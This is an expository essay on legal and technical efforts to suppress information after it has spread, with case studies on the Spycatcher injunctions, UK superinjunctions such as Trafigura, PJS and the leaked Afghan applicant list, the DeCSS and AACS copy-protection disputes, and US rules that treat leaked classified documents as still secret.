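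Lord Griffiths dissented in part and would have kept an injunction against the *Sunday Times*. The newspaper had bought the serial rights and printed its first extract two days before the book was published in America. It ran the extract only in its later editions, to avoid an injunction. All the judges agreed that it had to hand over its profits from that instalment. They also held that members of the security service owe the Crown a lifelong duty of confidence, but refused a general order against publishing whatever other officers might reveal in future.

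The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in 1991. It divided the case at 30 July 1987, when the House of Lords renewed the injunctions, rather than at the American publication sixteen days earlier. It found unanimously that the injunctions violated freedom of expression after that date, but by fourteen votes to ten that they had not done so before it. It reasoned that in July 1986 the book existed only as a manuscript, nobody knew exactly what it would contain, and apparently unimportant details could add up to something damaging.

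The European Court of Human Rights repeated an English judge's remark that the government's case had undergone "a curious metamorphosis", from an effort to keep information secret into one to protect MI5's reputation and deter imitators. The court doubted that silencing newspapers that had played no part in publishing the book was a legitimate way to pursue those aims. Louis-Edmond Pettiti, one of the ten judges who found a violation for the whole period of the injunctions, suspected that the government had always cared less about confidentiality than about hiding irregularities.

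Ministers stressed the legal protection that remained. According to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary debates, the Attorney General told MPs that the final injunctions had failed solely because of wide publication abroad. In Hansard (1991), his office conceded that the courts could not further restrain material made public "by whatever route", but said they could still restrain confidential material before it became public. Both statements are fair readings of the rulings. Together they create an awkward incentive, because an officer who breaches his duty by publishing widely enough in a country the courts can't reach frees everyone else to repeat what he disclosed.

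The government failed in its original aim. The Cabinet Secretary had sworn that any account based on Wright's work would do unquantifiable damage, and close to a million copies were in print abroad before the English trial began. But the injunctions delayed extended quotation in British newspapers by more than two years, and the lifelong duty of confidence was a legal gain for the government. It is hard to know whether that duty deterred later memoirists, because there is no record of the memoirs people decided not to write.

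### Superinjunctions and Trafigura

In the *Spycatcher* case, the press could report that it was under an injunction. A superinjunction also bans reporting that the injunction exists. This has a legitimate use when news of the order would defeat its purpose, for instance by prompting a blackmailer to publish before anyone can serve him with it. But it also prevents the public from learning that a court has restricted the press.

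In September 2009 Trafigura, an oil and commodities trader, obtained the order that made the term "super-injunction" famous. It barred the *Guardian* from reporting a confidential scientific study of waste dumped in Ivory Coast in 2006, or revealing that the injunction existed. Paul Farrelly, an MP, then tabled a parliamentary question that mentioned the order, and Trafigura's solicitors told the *Guardian* that it could not report the question. On 12 October the newspaper announced that a court order prevented it from reporting a question in Parliament, but did not identify the question.

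Parliament publishes its questions, so readers could look this one up. Within hours, bloggers and Twitter users had identified the question and the company and linked to the study, which was already on WikiLeaks, a website for leaked documents. The solicitors agreed to let the press report the question the next day and the study within the week. A superinjunction works only if everyone who knows about it stays silent, and English courts have no power to stop an MP from speaking in Parliament.

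Public concern led to a committee of judges and lawyers under Lord Neuberger, then head of the civil appeal courts. In its May 2011 report, the committee distinguished superinjunctions from the more common anonymised injunctions, which newspapers may report if they leave out the names. The press had been using the same word for both. The committee knew of only two true superinjunctions since January 2010. An appeal court had overturned one, and the other had lasted seven days. The committee recommended that judges grant superinjunctions only when strictly necessary and for as short a time as possible.

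### Secrecy and intrusion

*Spycatcher* established that a claim based on secrecy fails once the secret is out, but left it less clear whether a privacy claim does too. Lord Keith had suggested in the 1988 ruling that a person might still be able to stop private information from being published in England after it had appeared widely abroad. Judges adopted the idea gradually. In 2008 Mr Justice Eady refused to order a newspaper to take down intimate footage of Max Mosley, the head of world motor racing's governing body, because several hundred thousand people had already watched it and, he said, courts should not make "vain gestures".

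Three years later, in *CTB v News Group Newspapers*, Eady reached the opposite result. A married footballer had obtained an anonymised injunction against the publisher of the *Sun* over an alleged affair. Over the next five weeks or so, tens of thousands of people named him online. The publisher argued that the order was now useless, but Eady refused to lift it, for three reasons that the UK Supreme Court (2016) later quoted with approval. First, people had named the footballer only after the injunction, and a court should be slow to withdraw its protection because others had tried to defeat it. Second, coverage in every national newspaper would be far more distressing than information that people had to look up. Third, the publisher's eagerness to run the story suggested that the public had not yet heard enough of it.

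The last argument is weaker than it looks. A newspaper may want to publish a name that everyone knows because it has new details to sell, or because its readers enjoy seeing the story in print. The point about timing is more persuasive, because if mass defiance could end an injunction, anyone who disliked an order could defeat it by getting enough people to ignore it.

An MP then named the footballer in Parliament, and the publisher tried again to have the injunction lifted. Mr Justice Tugendhat accepted that the injunction would have failed if its purpose had been to keep a secret. But he thought its purpose was to prevent intrusion and harassment, and that the many people naming the footballer online showed how much his family needed protection. The injunction could not stop the taunting on the internet, but it still kept the story out of the newspapers.

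### PJS and the dissent

The UK Supreme Court tested this reasoning in *PJS v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2016). PJS was an entertainer with two young children and a famous spouse. In January 2016 the *Sun on Sunday* told him it would publish an account of his sexual encounters with another couple. The Court of Appeal granted a temporary injunction, which was effective for eleven weeks.

On 6 April an American magazine named him. His solicitors persuaded it to limit the story to its print edition and, online, to readers with US internet addresses. Articles followed in Canada and Scotland, which the injunction did not cover, and then his name spread across websites and social media. Newspapers in England complained loudly, and the *Sun* printed a model letter for readers to send to their MPs. Searches for the couple's names rose sharply.

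The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction on 18 April, saying that courts should not ban people from repeating common knowledge. A month later the Supreme Court restored it by four votes to one. Lord Neuberger accepted that a claim based on secrecy alone would probably fail, since by some estimates 20 to 25 percent of the population knew who PJS was, and many others knew how to find out. But he treated freedom from intrusion as a separate privacy interest, which each new publication could harm again even if many people already knew the facts.

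Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, expected a "media storm" if the injunction ended, with front-page stories, pictures and intimate details. He saw no public interest in the story that could justify this. Lord Neuberger added that without the injunction, anyone who searched for PJS's name for an unrelated reason would find prominent links to the story. While the order stood, search engines could block those links for users in England and Wales. Lady Hale thought the lower court had dismissed the children's interests too quickly. It had said they would inevitably find out one day, but she thought hearing the story from their parents at a suitable age was very different from hearing it during a wave of national publicity.

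Lord Toulson dissented. He agreed that there was no public interest in the story, but thought that its confidentiality had become so "porous" that secrecy was an illusion. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires judges to consider how far material has become available to the public. Mance read this as allowing them to consider the medium in which it was available. Toulson thought that Parliament meant availability from any source, because information passes freely between print, broadcasting and the internet. He accepted that repeated publication of an intimate photograph is a fresh intrusion each time someone sees it, but did not think this was true of facts already widely known. He doubted that newspaper coverage would do more lasting harm than PJS was already suffering, and he feared that courts would lose public respect if they appeared out of touch.

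The distinction between secrecy and intrusion is sound in principle, because being besieged by photographers harms a family however many strangers already know the story. But the UK Supreme Court had little evidence about how much intrusion an injunction can prevent. The majority relied on the belief that a story reaches more people, is more credible and can hurt more in a national newspaper than online. Neuberger acknowledged that this might change and that judges should then reconsider. He also raised the possibility that a single burst of publicity would hurt PJS less than months of hints, but thought the family's own view should carry some weight.

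The injunction achieved its stated aim, since the English newspapers never ran the story they had planned. The name still appeared on the internet, and the dispute surely made more people look for it. In November 2016 the publisher settled the case by paying PJS damages and costs and promising not to publish.

This reasoning would not have justified keeping the *Spycatcher* injunctions in place, because the government had no private life to protect and the public had a strong interest in knowing whether MI5 had broken the law.

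### The list of Afghan applicants

In the Afghan case, the government was trying to protect lives. In February 2022 a British official emailed a spreadsheet outside authorised government systems. The official believed it listed about 150 people, but it held information on 18,714 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them because they had worked with British forces before the Taliban took power. Some entries also identified relatives. The Ministry of Defence did not discover the mistake until August 2023, when someone posted extracts on Facebook. Facebook removed the post within days, but a few journalists had already heard about the leak.

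The ministry feared that the Taliban would hunt for the list if they learned it existed. It asked the High Court for an injunction while it arranged to bring the people in most danger to Britain. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary when the ministry applied, later said he had asked for an ordinary injunction of about four months. On 1 September 2023 Mr Justice Knowles granted what was apparently the first superinjunction to apply to the whole world, not just to named parties.

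The order could save lives only if the Taliban did not already have the list, would look for it once they heard of it, could obtain it, and would use it against people they could not otherwise identify. All four conditions were uncertain. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case, decided in May 2024 that the superinjunction should end. He thought it quite possible that the Taliban already knew about the leak. He also noted that the people on the list could not take precautions against a danger nobody had told them about, and that the government planned to help only a small proportion of them. Meanwhile, ministers were making decisions affecting thousands of lives and very large sums of money without public debate.

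The Court of Appeal reversed him that July. It gave more weight to the number of people who might be killed or tortured, which the ministry put at up to 100,000 including family members, and would not assume that the Taliban already knew of the leak. The judges disagreed mainly about how to act on poor information. Publicity could be fatal and irreversible if the Taliban did not know, but if they did, continued secrecy left people unwarned without protecting them.

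In early 2025 a new defence secretary, John Healey, asked Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, to review the danger. Rimmer reported in June that the Taliban had inherited a great deal of information from the previous Afghan government, and that merely appearing on the list was unlikely to make someone a target. He also suggested that the secret relocation scheme and the superinjunction might have made the list seem more valuable than it was. Chamberlain lifted the order on 15 July because Rimmer's findings had fundamentally undermined the evidence for it.

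By one measure, this was the most effective of the British orders, because no newspaper reported the leak for more than 22 months, although several newsrooms knew about it. It helped that the ministry knew which journalists had the story and could serve them with the order, and that the journalists did not want to endanger anyone on the list. The order also gave the government time to act. Healey told Parliament that about 900 applicants and 3,600 relatives had arrived or were on their way under a scheme created because of the leak. But an order against reporting could not restrain the person who had posted the extracts or remove any copies already in Afghanistan.

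Chamberlain said the superinjunction had shut down the ordinary mechanisms of democratic accountability and created a "scrutiny vacuum". It was in force throughout the July 2024 general election, when voters did not know that the government had lost the list or was running a secret scheme to deal with the consequences. Healey said the scheme had cost about £400 million so far and would cost about £850 million in total. In September 2025 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that the ministry could not say exactly what it had spent, because it had not recorded the scheme's costs separately. The estimate left out legal costs and compensation.

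Two days after the order ended, a judge allowed newspapers to report that the spreadsheet had also exposed more than 100 British officials, including special forces soldiers and intelligence officers. In October 2025 researchers gave the House of Commons Defence Committee a survey of affected Afghans, 49 of whom said that a relative or colleague had been killed because of the leak. The survey could not establish whether the killers had used the list, and former soldiers and interpreters were in danger anyway. But the reported deaths are a reason to be cautious about Rimmer's reassuring conclusion. They also strengthen the case for having warned people earlier, because keeping the leak out of British newspapers did not protect anyone whose details were already in the wrong hands.

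## DeCSS and the AACS key: copy protection for discs

In October 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared on the internet and let people copy films from DVDs. In May 2007 hundreds of thousands of web pages displayed a key that helped unlock high-definition discs. The film industry tried to remove both from the internet and failed. US courts upheld a ban on DeCSS long after it had become publicly available, because the law behind the ban did not depend on secrecy. The designers of the high-definition discs had planned for leaks and could make new discs that a leaked key would not open.

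### Why every player holds a key

A copy of a digital film is as good as the original, so the studios would not sell films on DVD until they had protection against copying. In 1996 the electronics and computer industries helped them develop the Content Scramble System, or CSS. According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2001), CSS used a mathematical formula to turn a film into gibberish, and the exact result depended on a set of keys, which are strings of ones and zeros. A player needed both the formula and a key to reverse the process. Manufacturers received both under a licence that required them to keep the keys confidential.

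A DVD had to play without a connection to the studio, so every player had to hold a key. The industry was therefore giving the key to the same customers it wanted to stop from copying. The key was hard to find inside a sealed machine, but a program that played DVDs on a computer had to use its key where the computer's owner could look.

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered one of these programs and extracted what they needed to unscramble DVDs. He seems to have wanted a DVD player for Linux, an operating system that had no licensed one. He wrote DeCSS, a program that saved an unscrambled copy of the film on the user's hard drive.

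Withdrawing the stolen key would not have helped much, because CSS keys were only 40 bits long and programmers who understood the formula could work out other players' keys too. Healey (2007), in *AACS Diggs a hole*, concluded that the industry could not repair the breach, which left every protected DVD open to copying. That made removing the program seem more urgent.

The industry's lawyers learned of DeCSS on 25 October 1999. According to the California Courts of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), they sent 66 letters in November to website operators and internet providers, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December the industry had counted at least 118 web pages, in 11 US states and 11 countries, that had carried the program or linked to it, and about 93 still did.

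### A lost secret and a banned tool

On 27 December 1999 the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued over DeCSS under California's trade secret law, naming every website operator it could identify. Programmers tried to spread the code as widely as possible before the hearing. Some handed out diskettes and leaflets at the courthouse, and others ran contests for new ways to distribute it.

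In January 2000 the trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. He thought that if publication on the internet destroyed a trade secret, thieves would have a reason to post what they stole as quickly and widely as possible. British judges had faced the same problem over *Spycatcher* and the footballer's injunction.

One defendant, Andrew Bunner, appealed, and an appeal court found the order an unconstitutional prior restraint. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision. It held that the order did not violate free speech if trade secret law justified it, and told the appeal court to decide whether trade secret law did.

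The appeal court decided in 2004 that it did not. A trade secret must get its value from not being generally known, and by the time of the order anyone who wanted DeCSS could download it. The court accepted that a secret might survive an obscure or short-lived internet posting, which might not reach the people who could use it. But programmers had been discussing how to break CSS since at least July 1999, so DeCSS had an eager worldwide audience from the start.

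The California Court of Appeal also had a good answer to the trial judge's worry about thieves. A court that refused a preliminary injunction could still punish the original wrongdoer after a trial. But under the association's theory, almost anyone who repeated the secret could be liable, because everyone had learned from the publicity how it got out.

The studios did better in New York, where they relied on the DMCA. That law forbids offering the public any technology designed mainly to get around the protection on copyrighted works. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, who had posted DeCSS with an article about it. That August, in the case first called *Universal v. Reimerdes*, Judge Lewis Kaplan barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The appeals court upheld the order in November 2001.

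Hundreds of other websites had posted DeCSS. This later helped Bunner, because a trade secret claim weakens as copies spread, but it did not help Corley, because a ban on a tool applies however many people have it. Such a ban is no easier to enforce than a trade secret once copies have spread, and Kaplan's order covered only Corley, his company and those acting with them.

The rule prohibited only some links. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Corley, explained that the studios had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for the link knew the program was on the other site, knew it was unlawful to offer it, and maintained the link in order to spread it. A newspaper that linked to *2600* only to report the dispute would probably have been safe.

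Neither order could bind Johansen, who wrote the program and lived in Norway. Prosecutors there charged him, but two courts acquitted him in 2003, ruling that he was entitled to access films on discs he had bought.

### Poems, a prime number and code as speech

Corley argued that DeCSS was speech, and that leaving the code out of his article would have been like describing a picture without printing it. Other people tried to prove the point by changing the form of the code. They put it in haiku, on T-shirts and in a film where it scrolled up the screen like the opening text of *Star Wars*. In 2001 the programmer Phil Carmody found a prime number that, when written in binary, was a compressed file of the DeCSS code. Any computer file can be read as a very large number, so protesters asked how a court could make a number illegal.

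The haiku was the stronger argument for treating code as protected speech. Programmers usually write source code, which people can read, and use another program to convert it into instructions a machine can run. Someone who reads either the DeCSS source code or the haiku learns how CSS works, and a patient programmer could turn either into a working program. It is hard to see why the Constitution should protect the haiku but not the source code.

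The appeal court agreed that code is speech but upheld the ban. According to LexPlug's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, the court found that the ban did not depend on the content of the speech and was a suitably narrow way to serve the government's substantial interest in preventing piracy. In the court's view, the law targeted what the code makes a computer do rather than what it tells a reader.

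DeCSS was a harder case for free speech than Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb because it was much easier to use. A DVD owner could run DeCSS by clicking on an icon, while a reader of *The Progressive* would have needed a large nuclear industry to make use of Morland's article.

People can learn from the same code that instructs a computer, so a court cannot ban one use without banning the other. Kaplan could have banned only the executable program and allowed the source code. That would have protected more speech but achieved almost nothing, because a programmer can quickly compile the source code into a working program.

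### A tree of keys

The companies behind HD DVD and Blu-ray, two competing high-definition disc formats, wanted copy protection that could survive a leak. The group, which included IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Sony, Disney and Warner Brothers, called its system the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). In *More AACS Cracking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007) noted that both formats were built in the expectation that someone would crack them, and he was waiting to see how well they would recover. They were designed to recover through revocation, which makes a leaked key useless for future products but does not remove copies of it.

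A mailing-list post, Infowarrior's *AACS*, reproduces an explanation of how a player opens a disc:

1. The player holds a few secret device keys, from which it can calculate a much larger set of processing keys.
2. Each film has its own title key. The disc carries several copies of it, locked with different processing keys.
3. The player finds a locked copy that it can open, and calculates the processing key for it.
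4. It uses the processing key to unlock the title key, and the title key to unlock the film.

A simplified example with eight players shows how this allows revocation. Suppose the licensing body creates 15 keys and arranges them in a tree. The top key is for all eight players. Below it are two keys for groups of four, then four keys for pairs, then one key for each player. Every player holds the four keys on its path through the tree. Player 3, for example, holds the key for all eight, the key for players 1 to 4, the key for players 3 and 4, and its own.

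While nobody has broken into a player, a disc needs only one copy of the title key, locked with the key for all eight. Then a hacker extracts all four keys from player 3. On new discs, the manufacturer replaces the single locked copy with three:

| Key that locks the copy | Players that can open it |
|---|---|
| Key for players 5 to 8 | 5, 6, 7 and 8 |
| Key for players 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Player 4's own key | 4 |

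The other seven players work as before, but player 3 has none of the three keys. A tree for about a billion players has 30 levels below the top, so excluding one player takes 30 locked copies, which use very little space on a disc that holds a film. AACS uses a more efficient version of the same idea.

Revocation cannot protect discs already sold. They still carry the copy locked with the key for all eight players, and nobody can change what is on them, so the leaked key will always unlock them.

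### From a hackers' forum to Digg

On 11 February 2007 a user called arnezami posted a processing key on Doom9, a forum about copying discs. He had found it by watching his computer's memory while it played a film. Because AACS had not yet excluded any players, existing discs all used the same processing key, which corresponds to the key for all eight players in the example. A person with suitable software could therefore use this one 32-character number to open almost every disc on sale.

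At first the licensing body, AACS LA, seemed unconcerned. According to a later account in Dark Reading, a computer security news site, it had said that publication of the key had "no adverse effect" on its ability to protect films. On 16 April it announced that it had revoked the keys of the two compromised programs, WinDVD and PowerDVD. But its lawyers also began writing to websites, including Google, to demand that they remove the number.

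In these letters, AACS LA claimed that publishing the key was trafficking in part of a tool for breaking copy protection, as posting DeCSS had been. Ordinary takedown notices allege copyright infringement, but AACS LA did not claim copyright in the number. EFF pointed out that the "safe harbor" for websites covers copyright infringement and might not cover this offence, so a site that promptly removed the key could perhaps still be liable for having hosted it. The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each "offer", so a thousand posts would bring damages of $200,000 to $2.5 million if a court counted each one separately.

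Digg, a news site in San Francisco with 25 employees, had obvious reasons to comply. Its users voted stories onto the front page, and on 30 April one popular story was a page urging people to spread the number. Digg deleted it. A user submitted a copy, which gained 15,492 votes before Digg deleted that too and closed his account, according to Search Engine Land's *Digg Gives In To User Revolt*.

On the afternoon of 1 May, Digg explained its policy, and users responded by submitting the key faster than staff could remove it. For a time, links to it filled the front page. Digg gave in at nine that evening. Its founder, Kevin Rose, put the key in the headline of his announcement and wrote that if the company lost in court, "at least we died trying". The computer scientist Edward Felten wrote in *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*, on the Princeton University blog Freedom to Tinker, that he suspected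 Digg was thinking more of its market share than of principle.

The number also appeared in a song that was played more than 45,000 times on YouTube within days, according to *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Tech. The singer said he found it funny that the industry was trying so hard to stop a number from spreading.

Nobody knows exactly how many pages carried the key, because all the counts are estimates from Google searches:

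- A student project, Stanford University's *Impact*, gives a rise from 9,410 results to more than 700,000 within a week.
- On 2 May alone, Writers Write's *HD-DVD Processing Code Spreads Despite Attempts to Stop It* (2007) reported 57,200 pages, and Zuckerman (2007), in *Does the number have lesson for human rights activists*, reported 320,000.
- On 4 May the count was almost 700,000, according to Boing Boing's *AACS vows to fight people who publish the key* (2007).
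- By the summer it was over 1.5 million, according to EDUCAUSE Review, a magazine on technology in universities.

The two figures for 2 May differ by a factor of more than five. The searches may have been hours apart, and people wrote the number with and without spaces. But even the lower count is about six times the starting figure, and the letters and Digg's deletions almost certainly caused most of the increase, since the key had attracted little attention for more than two months before then. The episode became a standard example of the Streisand effect.

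Some sites kept the number out for a while. Wikipedia's developers added it to the site's spam filter, which blocked any edit containing it, although editors could still write about the dispute. The Signpost's *Digg revolt over DVD key spills over to Wikipedia* reported that the key never reached the main page. Digg's staff had been unable to keep the number off their site, but an automatic filter could block it, at least in its usual form.

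### Revocation against the hackers

The first discs that excluded the compromised programs were due in shops on 22 May 2007. Customers who got them early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. But on 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that could copy the new discs. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported that it worked on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy. On 23 May, the day after the official release, an anonymous reader posted the new processing key in a comment on Freedom to Tinker.

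SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from another player earlier and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the others. According to Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), anyone could do the same by collecting several keys and releasing them one at a time. AACS LA could identify the player SlySoft had broken into and revoke its key too, but AACS LA's contracts gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before a key was revoked, so that they could update their products. Without that delay, new discs would not have worked in players people had already bought.

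The value of revocation therefore depends on speed. Suppose that hackers need *r* days to find a working key after new discs appear, and that the licensing body needs *c* days to get discs that exclude that key into the shops. Then

Share of the time that new releases are safe = *r* / (*r* + *c*)

Freedom to Tinker's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* guessed that hackers would extract keys from the updated programs within about three weeks. If extraction takes 21 days and replacing the extracted keys takes another 90, new releases are safe about 19% of the time. The post concluded that if hackers needed only a few weeks, the licensing body would be nearly as well off giving up. In May 2007 the safe period was zero, because SlySoft had its key before the discs went on sale.

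The industry did better in some later rounds. Hackers broke a version released in April 2008 within five days, and the next on the day it came out that August. But a version released in October 2008 apparently lasted until the following April. By the same formula, a six-month delay would keep new releases safe about two-thirds of the time. This helps the industry because a film probably makes much of its money soon after release. However, each safe period ends when a key leaks and all the discs from that period become readable at once.

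The need for new keys was a burden for hackers too. A speaker at a conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, claimed that hackers were breaking new versions faster than AACS LA could issue them. But the speaker thought the prospects for playing discs with free software were poor, because it would need a steady supply of fresh keys. DeCSS users had never faced this problem, since one program opened all DVDs.

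Revocation fails completely if a system's master key leaks. This happened in September 2010 to HDCP, a separate system that encrypts the signal between a player and a television. Someone published the master key from which the licensing body generated the keys for every device, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. HDCP had a blacklist for compromised devices, but anyone with the master key could generate new valid keys whenever old ones were blacklisted. The only real repair was a new system, which millions of existing televisions and players could not use.

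### Whether the letters were worth sending

Michael Ayers, who chaired the AACS business group, told Healey that the group wanted the letters to limit illegal copying until revocation took effect and to show that it would not stand by while people attacked its system. He told other reporters that the letters targeted tools, not debate, and that studios were already shipping discs the posted key could not open.

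The first reason is sensible, but the benefit was small. About five weeks passed between the letters and the new discs, and most people with the skill to use the key could have found it at any time since February. The letters could also have made it harder for newcomers to find the key for older discs, which revocation could not protect, but only if nobody had noticed the letters.

Felten thought the strategy illogical. In *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key*, published on Freedom to Tinker, he pointed out that the industry's real aim was to stop people from sharing copied films, which are enormous files. If it could not do that, it had no hope of stopping them from sharing a sixteen-byte key. He guessed that AACS LA had expected a few letters to be enough, and then kept sending them because stopping would have looked like defeat.

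His comparison of sizes is persuasive, although a few letters might have been enough if Digg's users had not reacted. They had good reasons to react. Another post on Freedom to Tinker called the reposting civil disobedience, and noted that people who want to defy a law look for a case where applying it seems especially inappropriate, breaking it does no real harm, and many others are breaking it too. AACS LA had helped create such a case by announcing that the key would soon be obsolete.

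The claim that the letters were legally prudent is only partly convincing. A trade secret owner who does nothing may lose protection, but AACS LA was relying on the DMCA, which did not require it to keep the key secret. The letters had one legal use, which was to make it harder for a site that received one to claim ignorance in a later lawsuit. But AACS LA does not appear to have sued anyone for posting the key. Richard Neff, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in *Studios Face Tough Battle Protecting Hi-Def DVDs* (2007), said that a new code would serve AACS LA better than "250,000 lawsuits" against hackers with no money.

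The letters failed to remove the key, and most of the damage was to AACS LA's reputation. There is no evidence that the revolt led to much more copying. Most people who sang the number or wore it on a T-shirt did not intend to copy a disc, and the industry's real defence did not depend on keeping the number secret.

The bans had more effect on what companies could sell. An established business with assets and an address in the United States has to obey a law that an anonymous poster can ignore. Seltzer (2005) noted in her course materials, *Internet Law 2005*, that Linux users still had trouble getting licensed software to play DVDs, six years after Johansen had apparently set out to solve that problem. In 2006, according to Crawford's newsletter *Cites & Insights*, the studios took action over a service that loaded DVDs onto iPods. In 2009 a federal judge stopped the software company RealNetworks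 from selling a program that saved DVDs to a computer.

This was a success for the studios, because many customers would have used a copying feature built into their player but would never look for a program from Antigua. It also restricted people who were not pirates. *Unintended Consequences* (von Lohmann, 2010) collects twelve years of cases in which companies used the DMCA's anti-circumvention rules against consumers, scientists and legitimate competitors.

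## Governments that treat leaked documents as still secret

When a classified US document leaks, the government usually can't stop the public from reading it. But it can order its employees and contractors to keep treating the document as secret, and it can refuse to say whether the contents are true. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government withhold evidence about a CIA prison in Poland, although a European court had already concluded that the prison existed. Judges have been less willing to stop other people from publishing. In 2020 a judge refused to block a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser.

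### The rule for employees

Under the Obama administration's rule, as under an earlier order by President George W. Bush, a leak does not declassify information. The rule covers the disclosure of "identical or similar information", and the word "similar" extends it beyond the leaked document. Without that word, one leaked cable might declassify every other document that reports the same facts. An official with the authority to declassify leaked information can still choose to do so.

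The rule faced a large test on 28 November 2010, when WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing US diplomatic cables from a collection of about 250,000. That day, the director of the White House budget office issued a memorandum, *WikiLeaks* (Lew, 2010), telling agencies to check that staff had no more access to secret networks than their jobs required, which could only help prevent future leaks. On 3 December the budget office addressed the current leak in a model notice, *Notice to Employees and Contractors Concerning Safeguarding of Classified Information* (2010). It told staff not to open documents marked classified on unclassified government systems, or on personal computers connected to those systems, because this could put classified material on an unclassified network. Staff could still read news reports that discussed the documents.

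The notice was less clear about what people could read at home. Another paragraph barred employees from classified material altogether unless they had a clearance and needed the information for their work. Kalish (2010), reporting for the news site NextGov, took the notice to cover personal computers generally. According to *Do Not Access Public Web Sites Containing Classified Information* (Feng, 2010), a NASA research centre told its staff only not to use government equipment to read or copy the material. The Air Force went further than the White House and blocked the websites of newspapers that had published cables, and the Library of Congress blocked WikiLeaks.

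The Library's block was awkward for its analysts who write briefings for Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2010) told them in a memo that they had to weigh their duty to protect classified information against their clients' need for authoritative research.

In January 2011 the Department of Defense's *Notice to DoD Employees and Contractors on Protecting Classified Information* told staff to "neither confirm nor deny" that any article or website contained classified information. The department normally requires an incident report and a thorough clean-up when secret material reaches an unclassified computer. For the WikiLeaks files, however, technicians only had to note each case and delete the file while holding down the Shift key. The notice explained that the leak was too extensive, and the usual procedure too expensive, to do more. People can often recover files deleted this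 way, so the department evidently did not think the contents needed much protection from later users of the computer.

The US government again treated leaked documents as classified in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. The Army blocked some of the coverage on its network. But within days, officials declassified some details of the agency's collection of Americans' telephone records so that they could defend it.

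### Lawyers who could look but not print

In April 2011 WikiLeaks and several newspapers published the military's assessments of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Within hours the Justice Department told the prisoners' lawyers that the files were still classified, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *For detainees’ lawyers, hands off leaked files*. The lawyers had security clearances, which obliged them to follow the government's rules on classified material, while anyone without a clearance could print the files or email them to friends. Joseph Margulies, who represented Abu Zubaydah, could not comment on his client's file. "Everyone else can talk about it," he said in a *New York Times* remark quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Guantánamo Attorneys Barred from Accessing, Discussing WikiLeaks Files* (2011).

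Another lawyer, David Remes, asked a federal court on 27 April to let him copy and publicly discuss the files on his client. The government opposed the request, the Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Opposes Attorneys' Free Use of WikiLeaks Documents* reported. In June the government relaxed the rule slightly, letting lawyers view the files on computers it had not issued. They still could not download, save, print or distribute anything, according to guidance quoted in emptywheel's *The Gitmo Lawyers' Information Gulag*. The guidance referred to "purported detainee assessments" while confirming that such assessments had leaked.

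Newspapers around the world were repeating allegations from the assessments, but the lawyer who knew most about a prisoner's case could not quote his file to rebut them. The Federation of American Scientists reported that one prisoner's lawyers asked a court to cancel the restrictions so that he could prepare a response. The government's better argument for the restrictions was that a lawyer who relied on a file in court might force it to say whether the file was genuine. It could hardly claim that a printed copy in a lawyer's office would tell an enemy anything new.

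### Official acknowledgement

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, but the agency may withhold some kinds, including properly classified ones. The agency loses this protection for information it has officially acknowledged. A leak does not count. Courts use a three-part test from *Fitzgibbon v. CIA*, a federal appeals court decision of 1990:

1. The information requested must be as specific as the information already released.
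2. It must match the information already released.
3. The earlier release must have been official and documented.

A newspaper report based on a leak does not count as official acknowledgement, however accurate it is. An official statement can also fall short if it is less specific than the request for records. For example, if a CIA director said in a speech that the agency once held prisoners in Europe, that would not acknowledge a prison in Poland. The acknowledgement must also come from the agency that has the records, so a remark by a senator or a foreign minister would not normally be enough.

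The reasoning behind the doctrine is that an official knows things a journalist can only report or guess. Published accounts may also be incomplete, or may repeat a cover story. One way to estimate how much an official confirmation tells people is

Information gained, in bits = log₂(1/*p*)

where *p* is the probability that a well-informed reader already gave the fact. If the reader thought it 10% likely, confirmation provides about 3.3 bits. At 50% it provides one bit, and at 99% only about 0.01. The affidavits in the *Progressive* case confirmed a bomb design that outside physicists had been unable to judge, so they told readers a lot. An official who confirms what several courts have already found tells readers very little. But the formula leaves out how a foreign government might react to the confirmation, which became the main issue in Abu Zubaydah's case.

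### The CIA site in Poland

In March 2002, Pakistani officials working with the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA believed to be a senior al-Qaeda lieutenant. The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) sets out what was already public about his detention. The CIA first held him at a site reportedly in Thailand, where interrogators waterboarded him. In December 2002 it moved him to a second site, which he and many others believe was in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that the CIA had tortured him in Poland and that the Polish authorities had not investigated properly.

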